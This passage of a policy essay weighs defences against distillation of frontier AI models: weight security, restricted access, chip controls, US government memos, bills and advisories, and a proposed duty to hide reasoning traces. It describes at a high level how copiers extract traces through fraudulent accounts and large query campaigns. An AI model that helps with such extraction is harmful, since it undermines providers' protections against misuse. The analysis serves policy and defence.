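| Topic-specific refusals | Help with dangerous subjects | Copiers seeking those particular skills | Harmless work can teach related skills, and other providers may refuse less |
| Chip controls | Computing power | Large laboratories in the restricted country | Smuggling and rented chips, and no effect on published weights |

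Securing a model's weights should come first, because theft makes its other protections pointless. A thief has the capability as soon as the stolen model runs, so *V* and *H* no longer matter. Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that weights are broadly considered the most important property for AI companies to protect, and warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention away from other threats.

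Toner's examples show that thieves already get into the industry's systems. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, so the Mercor hackers took about as much data as they would need to take to steal a model.

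Restricting access to a model is more thorough than hiding its traces, because it also denies outsiders the answers, grades and actions they could learn from. As of April 2026, Anthropic had given about 40 American and British organisations access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding software flaws. The restriction proved hard to maintain. ASIS International reports that Anthropic was soon investigating claims of unauthorised access, and that two days after Anthropic announced the investigation, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers and said it had many of the same capabilities as Mythos. In later tests, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, so Anthropic's restriction still kept some capability from outsiders.

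Restricting access to Mythos also excluded many defenders. Chinese banks and energy companies run some of the same software in which Mythos found flaws, but they couldn't use the model. So restricted access makes most sense for a short period, while the approved organisations fix the flaws they find and share the fixes with everyone.

Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its topic-specific refusals, but then moved to other models. A provider that uses refusals to withhold the most direct examples of hacking can also hide traces to limit what a copier learns from the harmless tasks that remain.

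Chip controls work differently because they lengthen *V*, *H* and *O* together. If a chip shortage adds three months to each, a group gets the capability three months later whether or not it can read the traces. CNAS points out that the controls also limit how much copied text a laboratory can use to improve its models. But enforcement is imperfect. IAPS says DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell, the most advanced chip that the controls were supposed to keep out.

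Hiding traces is easier for a provider than taking these measures, but it delays fewer people. That is a good reason to use it alongside them, as long as it doesn't take effort away from protecting the weights.

### What the US government has done

The US government has treated distillation mainly as theft by foreigners, and has put pressure on the copiers, not on the companies they copy. The White House memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) went to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The administration promised in the memo to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold copiers accountable. None of this requires a company to hide its traces. The memo recognises that distillation has legitimate uses, including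 in building open-weight models.

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43–0 the day before the memo came out. Officials would have 180 days to identify foreign copiers and the networks that sell them false accounts, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government would publish a list of the copiers and vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would allow more time to make American models safe.

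Harrigan and Whitesides introduced their own bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on. Standards under either bill could recommend hiding traces, but companies would be free to ignore them.

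A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from foreign theft while adopting AI faster, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

September's joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI addresses reasoning traces most directly, because it lists extracting them among the copiers' tactics. It also recommends altering responses to suspected copiers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but not the suspected copiers, about any such change. This is also advice, so each company still decides whether to hide its traces.

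The government's warnings show little sign of having deterred anyone so far. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. By Anthropic's account, which SCSP cites, operators affiliated with Alibaba ran their largest known campaign from 22 April, the day of the committee's vote, to 5 June. It produced 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

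The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, Just Security notes, but that did not prevent the campaign against Claude that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu. CNAS explains that the department does not count answers from a model's API as a controlled export, so listing a company may not prohibit American providers from selling it access. CNAS wants the president to use emergency powers to ban such sales.

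### Should hiding traces be a legal duty?

The argument for a duty to prevent leaks of reasoning traces is that providers have too little reason to prevent them on their own. A provider whose traces leak loses some of its lead over competitors, but the rest of the harm falls on the victims of a later cyberattack. Customers also like to see a model's reasoning, so a company that hides it for safety could lose business to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to all providers would remove that disadvantage.

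Leaks at different companies also add up. If three providers have equally strong models and each has a 20% chance of leaking its traces, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

> 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

assuming the leaks are independent. A laboratory needs only one good teacher. Careful work by two companies is therefore partly wasted if the third is careless, and a minimum standard for all of them would protect that work.

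A general duty to hide traces would nevertheless be a mistake on present evidence. Developers could not comply with it and still publish open-weight reasoning models, because users of such a model can always read its traces. Lawmakers would have to ban these models or exempt them. A ban would stop American releases but not Chinese ones, and an exemption would keep the largest source of readable traces available.

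A legal duty to hide traces would also make it easier for companies to refuse outside scrutiny, because a company that now has to defend hiding traces from auditors could say that the law requires it. O'Shei already objects that leading developers are starting to treat traces like proprietary weights. Toner warns more generally that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

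A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would apply only to closed models with a dangerous capability that no open-weight model yet has. Their developers would have to test whether outsiders can extract the traces, let an independent party repeat the test, and report serious leaks to the government and to other providers with the same weakness. This would reduce *L*, which companies can control, without forcing them to hide traces that pose no danger.

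Such a law should guarantee auditors access to the full traces. Toner describes auditors working inside a company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement, so sensitive material stays under the company's control. The duty should also end for each capability once an open-weight model matches it, because hiding a closed model's traces would no longer delay anyone who wanted that capability.
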